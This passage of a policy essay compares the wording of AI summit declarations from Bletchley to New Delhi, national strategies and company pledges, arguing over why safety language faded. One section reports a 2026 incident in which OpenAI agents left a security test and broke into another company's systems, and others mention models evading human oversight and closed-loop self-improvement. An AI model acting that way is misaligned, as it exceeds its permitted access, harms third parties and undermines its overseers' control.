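The competition view has the most trouble explaining why the United States and China agreed in the autumn of 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI risk. They had already said in May that they would work on guardrails together, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). If competition drives out safety language, it should do so first between the two countries with the most to win. They were already rivals in October 2023, when the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China about two weeks before both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

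Defenders of the view can reply that a government that wants to win can also come to want rules, because going faster is not always in its country's interest. Some dangers are shared, since a model that helps criminals break into American banks can help them break into Chinese ones. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, argued that the release of Mythos and the American ban had shocked the G7 leaders into redefining their interests in AI regulation, though they all still wanted to stop China from winning.

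Rivals can also benefit from controlling access to a technology. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war. Five years later they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them keep their nuclear weapons while most other countries promised never to acquire any. They cooperated because they feared an accidental war and did not want more nuclear powers, but they kept competing. An American-Chinese channel for AI incidents would likewise require each side to give up little. Donald Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation fits the view that framing follows competition, since he objected to the kind of measure that might slow American companies.

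Self-interest can also explain China's public position. On the last day of the Evian summit, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation. Chinese developers offer cheap or free models that anyone can download, so openness helps them win users whom American restrictions shut out. Xi Jinping's call for human control of AI could also serve China if common rules slowed the leading American companies.

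According to this reply, a government is pursuing its interest whether it praises growth, warns of danger, restricts access or offers it to everyone. An analyst who picks the interest after hearing the speech can therefore never be wrong. The view is useful only if its proponents specify beforehand which governments will gain from which framing, and what those governments will refuse to pay for.

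### What the view predicts

If framing follows competition, safety language should fade soon after news about rivals or expected profits, such as the release of DeepSeek's model in January 2025. It should fade most in the countries competing for the lead. Countries that mainly import AI would be expected to talk about access and sovereignty, whether or not they share the leading countries' fear of losing a race.

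If framing follows competition, concern about danger would usually return as concern about security. Governments would favour measures that restrain others or cost their own companies little, such as export controls, hotlines and exchanges of information. They would protect research useful for cyber defence before research on loss of control. They would rarely impose binding limits on their own developers, and those limits would mostly depend on similar limits elsewhere. A leading government imposing costly limits on its own companies while its main rival did nothing would be strong evidence against the view.

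An accident with no foreign culprit, such as a domestic company's AI system causing serious damage at home, would most clearly distinguish this view from the attention-cycle view. Public alarm would bring safety framing back if the attention-cycle view is right, whereas if framing follows competition, the government would treat the accident as one company's failure, or look for a foreign threat in it, and continue to compete.

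## The view that the first safety agenda was too narrow

Some people welcomed the move away from catastrophic risk because they thought the Bletchley agenda had been a mistake from the start. Rights groups and trade unions, the Indian government, and two computer scientists at Princeton have all argued something like this, but for different reasons, and they would not have agreed on a replacement.

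### Existential risk and present harms

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations and experts sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated it with two campaign groups, and the signatories included Mozilla and the main American union federation. They called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with the remote existential risks of frontier AI, and said the companies building that AI were trying to shape the rules. They wrote that, meanwhile, employers were firing people by algorithm, lenders were judging applicants by postcode, and police were using discredited software to predict crime. Amnesty International, which also signed, pointed out that Sunak had just promoted AI for catching benefit fraud, despite research showing that such systems discriminate.

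Critics had responded similarly to the Future of Life Institute's call that March for a pause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that talk of imagined futures distracted from exploited workers and the growing power of a few companies.

The critics had better evidence than the people who warned of extinction. In the Netherlands, for example, a tax authority algorithm had helped cast suspicion on thousands of innocent families who claimed childcare benefits, whereas nobody had seen an AI system escape human control. Evidence of catastrophic risk was still thin in February 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the science in *International AI Safety Report* at the request of the Bletchley governments. They judged that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were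 improving in relevant abilities. They described AI-enabled scams and blackmail as well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms were.

A danger may be large even if the evidence for it is thin. Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may adopt useless rules, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. The critics' stronger point was that if ministers spend two days discussing extinction, they may have two fewer days to discuss benefit fraud software.

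Some critics also suspect the motives behind the warnings. O'Sullivan (2025) argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety fears had taken over the AI debate about once a year since the pause letter, and that humanlike metaphors misdirect public concern. But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Williams (2026) noted in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many well-informed people with no obvious product to sell, including successful forecasters, take the prospect of superintelligence seriously.

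### India's case for "impact"

India's complaint was about access to AI. Bengio and colleagues reported that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by MP-IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi, noted that people speak over 7,100 languages but AI works well in only a few. Safety tests in London do not help a farmer whose language the model handles badly. India has 22 official languages, and its government has paid for translation systems. It also offers start-ups cheap access to about 34,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models.

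MP-IDSA also feared that rich countries might use words such as "safe" and "responsible" as a cover for "technology denial". The phrase has a history in India. After the country tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries tightened their controls on nuclear technology. The American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's best models made this fear somewhat more plausible.

Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's lead organisers, listed its aims in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*. He wanted to empower people, promote innovation, widen access to computing power and data, and present India as "the service provider for AI for the whole world". The last aim is a trade policy, so India's case also partly supports the competition view, though its argument for wider access would be sound even without this commercial interest.

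Singh's case against the old agenda was weaker. He accepted that the risks existed, but said conversations had "moved on from Bletchley Park" and that "the worst has not come true" in two years. Few people had predicted a catastrophe by 2026, so the absence of one was poor evidence against the warnings. Transformer noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their newest models.

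India's delegates at Bletchley stressed the need for a shared understanding of frontier risks, according to MP-IDSA, so India had not always treated access and safety as competing subjects. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, complained to Transformer that safety discussions had left out expertise from the Global South. She and her partners responded by starting a research network on AI safety to bring more countries into the work.

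### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned whether AI needs exceptional treatment. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared it to electricity and the internet. They considered AI important but "normal", meaning that people can keep control of it, as they have of other powerful technologies, without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

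Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, giving governments many chances to step in. They argue that after researchers develop a method, companies have to build products with it, and people then have to change how they work. Electric power took almost forty years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, and failures like this make hospitals cautious about adopting new tools.

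Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developer or user, "speculative". They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the question. No measurement could settle the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade, because that depends on what people have yet to do. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a system that follows orders too literally to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones.

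They still support safety research and ask for more money to study AI's risks. But they oppose "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to confine powerful AI to a few actors through licences or export controls, because they think it would concentrate the market, so that one flaw in a popular model could expose everyone who relies on it. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, they would improve mail filters and train staff, because a model cannot distinguish a marketer from a thief when either asks for a persuasive email.

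They also rank inequality, job losses and surveillance above catastrophic risks, which brings them close to the rights groups. Not all of the groups' allies agree with them. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, rejected the label. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, thought the argument did not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

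Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with their opponents is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, in which this happens within a few years, treats it as central. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that even recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the software.

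By July 2026 the claim was conditional. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In September Narayanan wrote that a fully closed loop, with no human steps left, could cause people to lose control of AI, and that it would be a better target for regulation than computing-power thresholds. He still doubted that such a loop would produce superintelligence. But a rule against closed loops would apply to a handful of frontier developers and to work inside their laboratories, which was roughly the scope the Bletchley summit had chosen.

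### Did the wider agenda include the neglected harms?

Governments could accept all of these arguments and still discuss catastrophe. The signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. The Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights, fairness and privacy, so the critics were objecting more to its emphasis than to a complete omission.

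Later summits do not seem to have corrected that emphasis with firmer texts on rights and work. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that the New Delhi Declaration fell short on human rights and set up no way to track its voluntary commitments. The article came from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, rights groups and academics. On labour, Singh told Transformer he hoped AI companies would share data on how people use their models, so that governments could plan retraining, but he called this a "work in progress". Retraining may help people whose jobs disappear, but it offers no remedy to people wrongly fired by an algorithm.

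Alanoca and Okolo concluded that the summits had never made "societal impact" central and had now pushed it aside altogether. Most of the attention that shifted away from catastrophic risk went to growth and access, so India got much of what it asked for and the rights groups got little.

The *International AI Safety Report* covers scams, job losses and weakened human judgement alongside loss of control, so it is often a good answer to anyone who thinks the two kinds of harm need separate agendas. Kapoor helped to write it, Narayanan advised on it, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that safety and security "remain critical priorities". But the 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 one. Bengio and colleagues dropped copyright, environmental effects, and two of the critics' main concerns from 2023, bias and privacy. They did so to concentrate on risks at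 the frontier, partly because a new United Nations panel could cover the rest.

Breadth has drawbacks even for a long scientific report, and they are greater for a short summit. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, a group that organises talks on AI governance, worried that New Delhi's seven themes diluted what had begun at Bletchley, and told Transformer that a good consultant would pick one or two. To avoid this, Velasco and colleagues proposed adding a second, broader track on public-interest uses of AI while a small group of leading countries and companies worked on frontier safety.

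### Who attended, who drafted and who signed

Attendance at the summits grew enormously, but outsiders gained little more influence. Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reported that Sunak's representative, Matt Clifford, blamed the small venue for the limit of 100 people at Bletchley. Others met at the AI Fringe, a series of events in London and elsewhere that week. Paris had a steering committee with members from outside government, but restricted access to the main summit. New Delhi admitted the public, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) put attendance at 300,000, half the recorded figure that Alanoca and Okolo cite. But the organisers kept civil society groups out when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues observed that such groups are increasingly invited to speak but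 rarely help to set the agenda.

The drafting is a better test. India set up seven working groups to inform the declaration. An Indian official or expert led each one, with co-chairs drawn from 13 other countries. Kenya and Egypt co-chaired the group on access to AI resources, and Brazil and Japan co-chaired the one on safe and trusted AI. The 13 countries had more say than in 2023, but all except Egypt had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which addressed catastrophic harm, that year.

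The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusion to safety, and only ten countries and the European Union, all of them rich, backed its leaders' declaration. France, another rich country, then moved the Paris summit towards economic opportunity, though India co-chaired it. The agenda was therefore widening before a country from the Global South hosted a summit, and at first it widened while the number of leading signatories fell.

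Wider participation probably explains much of what the New Delhi text added, such as the attention to languages and shared computing power. It may also have kept the safety passage short, since most of the signatories have no frontier developer to question and an AI superpower has little reason to discuss its security worries with them, a point Lucia Velasco raised in Transformer. But it cannot explain why governments that signed both texts agreed to drop the warning of catastrophe, a change over which hosts had more influence than new members did.

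### What the incidents of 2026 change

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents left a security test and broke into another company's systems. The incident makes it harder to call the risks of frontier AI remote. It also makes present and future harms harder to distinguish, because an AI system did real damage by acting in a way its developer had not intended.

The critics mostly accept those facts but dispute how they are described. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) blamed ordinary failures of company safeguards and saw no evidence that the agents were beyond control. In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) quoted with approval the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thought the episode showed a need for much better testing and isolation but objected to a popular account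 of "secret AI civilizations". The critics have a point, since OpenAI did stop the agents. The incident does not show that people would be unable to stop a more capable system, and it gives no usable estimate of the chance of extinction.

The OpenAI incident is more awkward for the normal-technology argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that a system which broke rules to reach its goal would face "immediate shutdown and redesign", yet OpenAI noticed warning signs weeks before it shut the agents down. They had also said that AI's risks arise in deployment, but this harm came from a test inside a laboratory. They could fairly reply that stronger defences on the victim's side would have limited the damage, and that they had recommended resilience all along.

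### Signs of a correction

If governments were correcting a narrow agenda, their declarations should have added topics more than they replaced them. Warnings about catastrophe would take up a smaller share of each new declaration but remain in some form, while passages on discrimination, privacy and work would become longer and firmer. Countries without frontier developers would have led the change, and their national strategies would have stressed access and skills before 2023, as India's did in 2018.

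If the change in agenda was a correction, it would follow new members or new evidence of everyday harm. It should not be expected to speed up in the weeks after a rival released an impressive model, as the competition view predicts. Funding for research on present harms would grow without a matching cut to research on loss of control. After incidents like those of 2026, governments would return frontier risks to the agenda without removing access and labour. If the governments that dropped catastrophic risk also weakened their protections against discrimination and surveillance, that would be strong evidence against this view, because they would be abandoning the critics' priorities too.

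## How far the wording of the summit declarations changed

Each of the four summits produced one main text. The four texts total about 3,500 words, few enough to count by hand. A count can show when each kind of language faded and whether anything replaced it.

### Counting the words

The texts are *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Paris statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, and the New Delhi declaration of the AI Impact Summit.

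The count covers six groups of words. It includes section headings but leaves out titles, paragraph numbers, footnotes and lists of countries. Plurals, closely related words and hyphenated compounds count, so "harmful" is counted with "harm", "inclusivity" with "inclusive" and "risk-based" with "risk". "Cybersecurity", "safeguards" and "developing" do not count.

Because the texts differ in length, the table shows each count with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets. For example, the Bletchley Declaration contains "safe" or "safety" 15 times in 1,135 words, a rate of 13.2 per 1,000.

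| Words | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of text | 1,135 | 682 | 796 | 916 |
| safe, safety | 15 (13.2) | 12 (17.6) | 6 (7.5) | 0 |
| risk | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| harm | 4 (3.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| secure, security | 1 (0.9) | 2 (2.9) | 2 (2.5) | 4 (4.4) |
| inclusive | 6 (5.3) | 5 (7.3) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| growth, development | 7 (6.2) | 7 (10.3) | 9 (11.3) | 13 (14.2) |

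Words for danger declined before "safety" did. "Harm" disappeared after Bletchley, and the rate for "risk" fell by almost two-thirds at Seoul, six months later. The rate for "safety" rose at Seoul, then fell by more than half at Paris and to zero in New Delhi.

The rise in "growth" and "development" overstates the change in emphasis, because "development" can also mean building software. At Bletchley, six of the seven uses concern economic or social development, and the seventh is about developing AI safely. In New Delhi, only seven of the thirteen concern the economy or people's skills, and the rest refer to research, new platforms or building AI systems. Counting only the relevant uses, the rate rises from 5.3 to 7.6, instead of from 6.2 to 14.2. The new emphasis is clearer in the words "access" and "adoption", which appear seven and six times in the New Delhi text and never in the Bletchley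 Declaration.

Small differences in the table mean little, because one more use of a word in the New Delhi text would raise that word's rate by 1.1. Bletchley's only use of "security" is in the phrase "food security". The fall in "risk" from 18 uses to none is far too large to be an accident of drafting.

### Why another count gives 82

Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a web page by an Indian specialist in technology policy, gives much higher counts of "safety" and "safe": 82 for Bletchley, 38 for Seoul, 6 for Paris and 0 for New Delhi. These counts also fall, but the drop looks far steeper and starts one summit earlier.

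The likely reason is that Abraham counted more documents for some summits than for others. The page describes an analysis of "major outcome documents" but doesn't list them. At Seoul, leaders agreed on a declaration and an annex about safety research, and companies made separate pledges. "Risk" appears 4 times in the declaration, once in the annex and 21 times in the pledges, for a total of 26, which matches Abraham's figure. The same three documents, including their titles, contain "safe", "safely" or "safety" 38 times. The figure of 6 for Paris matches the count for the statement alone.

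The declaration accounts for only 15 of the uses in the Bletchley figure. Most of the other 67 probably come from papers that the UK government published around the summit, such as the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

Raw totals from sets of different sizes can exaggerate a trend because they also measure how much each host published. Suppose one host publishes five papers, the next publishes one, and every paper uses "safety" ten times. The total falls from 50 to 10, although the emphasis on safety hasn't changed. Abraham calculated that total safety references dropped by 84.2 per cent between Seoul and Paris. In the two main texts they dropped by half, or by 57 per cent after adjusting for length. Between Bletchley and Seoul, Abraham's total fell by more than half, while the rate in the main texts rose by a third.

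Pooling documents has some merit, because a host that publishes many papers on safety has shown more interest in it than a host that publishes none. But a fair comparison would pool the New Delhi papers too, and their total would almost certainly be above zero, since one of that summit's seven working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI".

Abraham's page lists ten groups of words as absent from the New Delhi Declaration. Nine of them are absent, including those for safety, risk, harm, human rights and frontier models. The page is wrong about the tenth, words beginning with "open", because the declaration recommends "Open-source AI applications".

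Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted references to safety in the declarations alone and found 15, 14, 6 and none. Their count appears in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. Their Seoul figure is two higher than the table's, perhaps because they included the title and the word "safeguards".

### From "catastrophic" to "robust"

The governments at Bletchley warned of catastrophe in the fourth paragraph of their declaration, after praising what AI could do for health, education and the climate. They said the harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional", and that the dangers were hard to predict because people do not fully understand what the most advanced models can do. They said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and asked for testing and more research. The passage therefore does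 all four things Entman thought framing could do.

In Seoul, the leaders dropped the warning and described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". Five of the twelve uses counted under "safety" are in some version of this trio, which explains much of the word's high rate there. Three more are in the names of other meetings or documents, two are in the stock phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", and two refer to safety institutes and safety research. Leaders had started to treat safety as something governments organise and fund, and they wrote less about what might go wrong.

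The table leaves out the statement that ministers issued the next day, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduced alongside the leaders' text. The ministers used the word "severe" eight times. They wrote about models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons or might evade human oversight, and they planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had never agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI before. The ministers were more specific about the dangers than the governments at Bletchley had been, so anyone who counts only the main texts will date the retreat from risk too early.

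The ministers wanted proposals on thresholds in time for Paris, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds or frontier AI. Its signatories wrote that enjoying AI's benefits "depends on advancing Trust and Safety", and commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. Elsewhere, safety appears in a list with sustainable development, gender equality and intellectual property. The signatories gave more space to energy use, jobs, market concentration and a new platform for public-interest AI.

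The New Delhi text has a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI", which begins by calling "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the basis for building trust and maximising benefits. The section's second sentence looks like a reworking of one from the Bletchley declaration. Governments wrote in 2023 that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent", and in 2026 that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

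The section names no attackers, accidents or failures that the AI should be secure against, and gives no special responsibility to the companies that build the most capable models. It recommends "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. In Entman's terms, it recommends remedies without describing the problem. That makes it a weak example of security framing, which normally involves an enemy.

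Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who campaigns for safety, gave the New Delhi agreement some credit. He called its commitments "not completely inconsequential" and hoped that countries would build binding legal commitments on them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

### Which other words disappeared

The New Delhi declaration changed the wording on inclusion as well as safety. The working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" corresponds to the section on "Secure and Trusted AI", and the group on "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" corresponds to the section on "Access for Social Empowerment". Singh and colleagues also noted that the first group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of resources for testing and deploying AI in the Global South. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons", which appears to be much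 the same thing.

India had complained for years that richer countries were excluding others from AI, so it is odd that India dropped the word "inclusive". The changes make more sense as concessions to win American support. CSIS reported that American officials had disliked similar language in the Paris statement. The United States endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not contain "multilateral", "inclusive", "diversity", "environment" or "sustainable". This evidence is circumstantial, since other governments may have wanted some of the same changes and the drafters have not explained them. But it suggests that safety may have been dropped along with a larger group of words that American officials disliked.

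The changes in wording count against the idea that governments were correcting a narrow agenda. The Paris statement fits that idea fairly well, since its signatories added work and energy, mentioned human rights three times, and kept some language on safety. But the New Delhi signatories dropped human rights along with safety. They also left out privacy, fairness and bias, all of which the Bletchley Declaration mentions. Their text on work covers training people but not how employers should treat them.

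Removing every trace of a word from a long negotiated text usually takes some effort, so boredom does not explain the pattern well either. Officials who had merely lost interest in safety could have left in a phrase like "safe, secure and trustworthy", since keeping it would have required nothing of them and diplomats reuse such phrases out of habit.

### What the companies promised

Companies made voluntary pledges at both Seoul and New Delhi. The UK government announced that 16 companies from countries including China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. More joined later. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, during training. They also agreed to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and publish their plans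 before the Paris summit.

In their strongest promise, the companies said they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if those precautions failed, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A company that keeps this promise may have to abandon a product that has cost it billions of dollars.

The promise has large gaps. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside advice, and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It could set them so high that it never has to stop. It can also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Still, outsiders can read the published plan and point out when the company departs from it.

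In New Delhi, thirteen companies signed the Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Singh and colleagues. Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed both sets of commitments. The first commitment is to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and productivity. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* reported that the companies should publish these by the next summit. The second is to improve how they test models in neglected languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* noted that it leaves companies "flexibility" in choosing tools and methods.

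| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at launch | 16 | 13 |
| Main subject | Severe risks from frontier models | How people use AI, and how well it works across languages |
| What companies publish | A safety plan with risk thresholds | Anonymised statistics on use |
| When a company must hold back a model | When it cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | Never |

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) listed the second set under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". The heading overstates the commitments' focus on safety, though testing in more languages may well improve it. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in a language its developer has hardly tested. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called the language commitment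 clear but nonbinding, and credited it to years of research and advocacy. The language commitment addresses India's complaint about access better than anything in the declaration itself.

The New Delhi commitments did not cancel those made in Seoul. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety plans in 2025, as governments were losing interest in the subject. The later pledges show what the Indian hosts chose to ask for, so they are not evidence that the companies had stopped keeping their earlier ones.

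### The ministers' forewords

Each summit had a different host and theme, so a change in wording might only reflect a change of subject. The *International AI Safety Report* offers a check because its subject stayed largely the same and ministers wrote forewords for the January 2025 and February 2026 editions. The second edition focuses more on frontier risks than the first, so its forewords should, if anything, contain more about danger.

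In their joint foreword to the 2025 edition from Bengio and colleagues, Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of Britain called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". They also wanted countries to "master the risks", and wrote that nobody would adopt AI without safety, because "safety brings trust!" The foreword appeared less than a month before the Paris summit, so opportunity framing was already well established, with safety treated as a condition for success.

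A year later, Britain's new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote the foreword to a scientific report about AI risk. He used the word "safety" only when naming the report, and did not use "risk" or "harm" at all. He praised the report for improving the understanding of AI's capabilities, and hoped that AI would deliver "security, opportunity and growth".

By contrast, Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, used "safety" five times in the foreword, not counting the names of the report and the Bletchley summit. Vaishnaw praised tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises certain precautions if its model reaches a given level of ability. Vaishnaw also described the world's systems for managing AI risk as immature, and tied safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power.

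The three forewords suggest that the host's own attitude cannot fully explain why the New Delhi declaration left out the word "safety", though the sample is tiny and a polite minister may adapt to the occasion. An Indian minister discussed safety at length in a foreword he signed the same month India issued the declaration. Singh and colleagues also thought that India had remained committed to discussing safety, although it did not push for the word in the declaration. The British foreword fits the wider trend better, even though Britain had started the summits and still paid for much of the work on safety.

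### Geneva and the turn to trust

On 12 August 2026, the Swiss government chose "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme of the 2027 summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). BAKOM described the summit's two priorities as seizing AI's opportunities for prosperity and progress, and fostering "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has returned, but it applies to how people use AI, whereas at Bletchley governments also wanted companies to develop it safely. That difference matters for loss of control, because a model can cause damage during testing, before it has any customers.

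The theme commits the organisers to very little, and they left the plan open enough to respond to new developments. AI can change a lot in ten months, so they may still give frontier risks a large place on the programme.

Words such as "trust", "trusted" and "trustworthy" have become more common in the declarations. They appear three times in the Bletchley Declaration and five times in the shorter New Delhi text, an increase from 2.6 to 5.5 per 1,000 words. The change matters because trust depends on what people believe about a system, which may not match how safe it is. People can trust a dangerous system because it has worked well so far, or distrust a safe one because they have read too many alarming headlines. A government that mainly wants trust could therefore pursue it through advertising as well as by making AI safer.

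Word counts cannot detect that kind of change, since they treat "safety" the same way in a warning and in a slogan. They also cannot show who asked for a word to be removed, although drafts help establish when it was removed. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains the Paris text as it stood on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. That version already had all six references to safety, and none changed before adoption. Vance's attack at the summit on talk of safety therefore had no effect on how the statement dealt with safety.

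The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration that officials circulated on 10 February 2026, nine days before the leaders met. The draft is almost identical to the final text and already lacks the words "safe", "risk" and "harm", although the working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" had met under that name in Chennai two months earlier. Negotiators must therefore have settled on the new wording before any of the speeches in New Delhi, including the one in which Kratsios rejected global governance.

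The absence of a word from a declaration does not prove that a government has stopped the work it describes. Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration in the same month that its AI Security Institute helped publish the second *International AI Safety Report*, for which the institute provided staff.

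## Whether national AI strategies changed together

A national strategy is a better guide to a single government's priorities than a summit declaration, which reflects what one host wanted and what dozens of guests would accept. The government chooses the strategy's wording itself and has to fund whatever it commits to. If the attention-cycle view is right, safety language should have faded about equally in most countries. If the competition view is right, it should have faded most in the countries competing to lead in AI. If governments were correcting a narrow agenda, they should have strengthened their rules on everyday harms while safety language faded.

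### Washington's two reversals

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. It also directed agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination and support workers, so it covered much of what critics found missing at Bletchley. A president can issue or cancel an executive order without a vote in Congress. Donald Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later ordered officials to write a new plan.

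The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign rules for frontier AI. The administration recommended limiting federal AI money for states with burdensome AI laws, but it also wanted more research on interpretability, meaning how a model arrives at its outputs, and on keeping AI systems under control. CSIS counted 55 uses of the word "security" in the plan. Much of the earlier research agenda had survived, mostly as a matter of national security, though CSIS found few details on how the administration meant to carry it out.

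For the next nine months the administration put more visible effort into stopping state rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override them.

After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described a "remarkable shift" among officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order that would let companies release such models only once they were "proven safe".

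Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump's explanation that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead in AI.

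Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release those models to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and Trump added a clause that rules out reading the scheme as a basis for compulsory licences. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order does not directly mention testing and gives only a consultative role to the agency with the government's own AI evaluators.

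The order frames AI almost entirely as a security issue. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. The threats in the order come from criminals and foreign adversaries, and it doesn't mention models that act against their developers' wishes. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Tanner and colleagues reported that it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

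Ten days after saying it was not imposing any mandatory licence, the government forced Anthropic to cut off its foreign users. It was willing to impose a requirement on an American company to keep a capability away from foreigners, but it was not willing to require that a model be tested.

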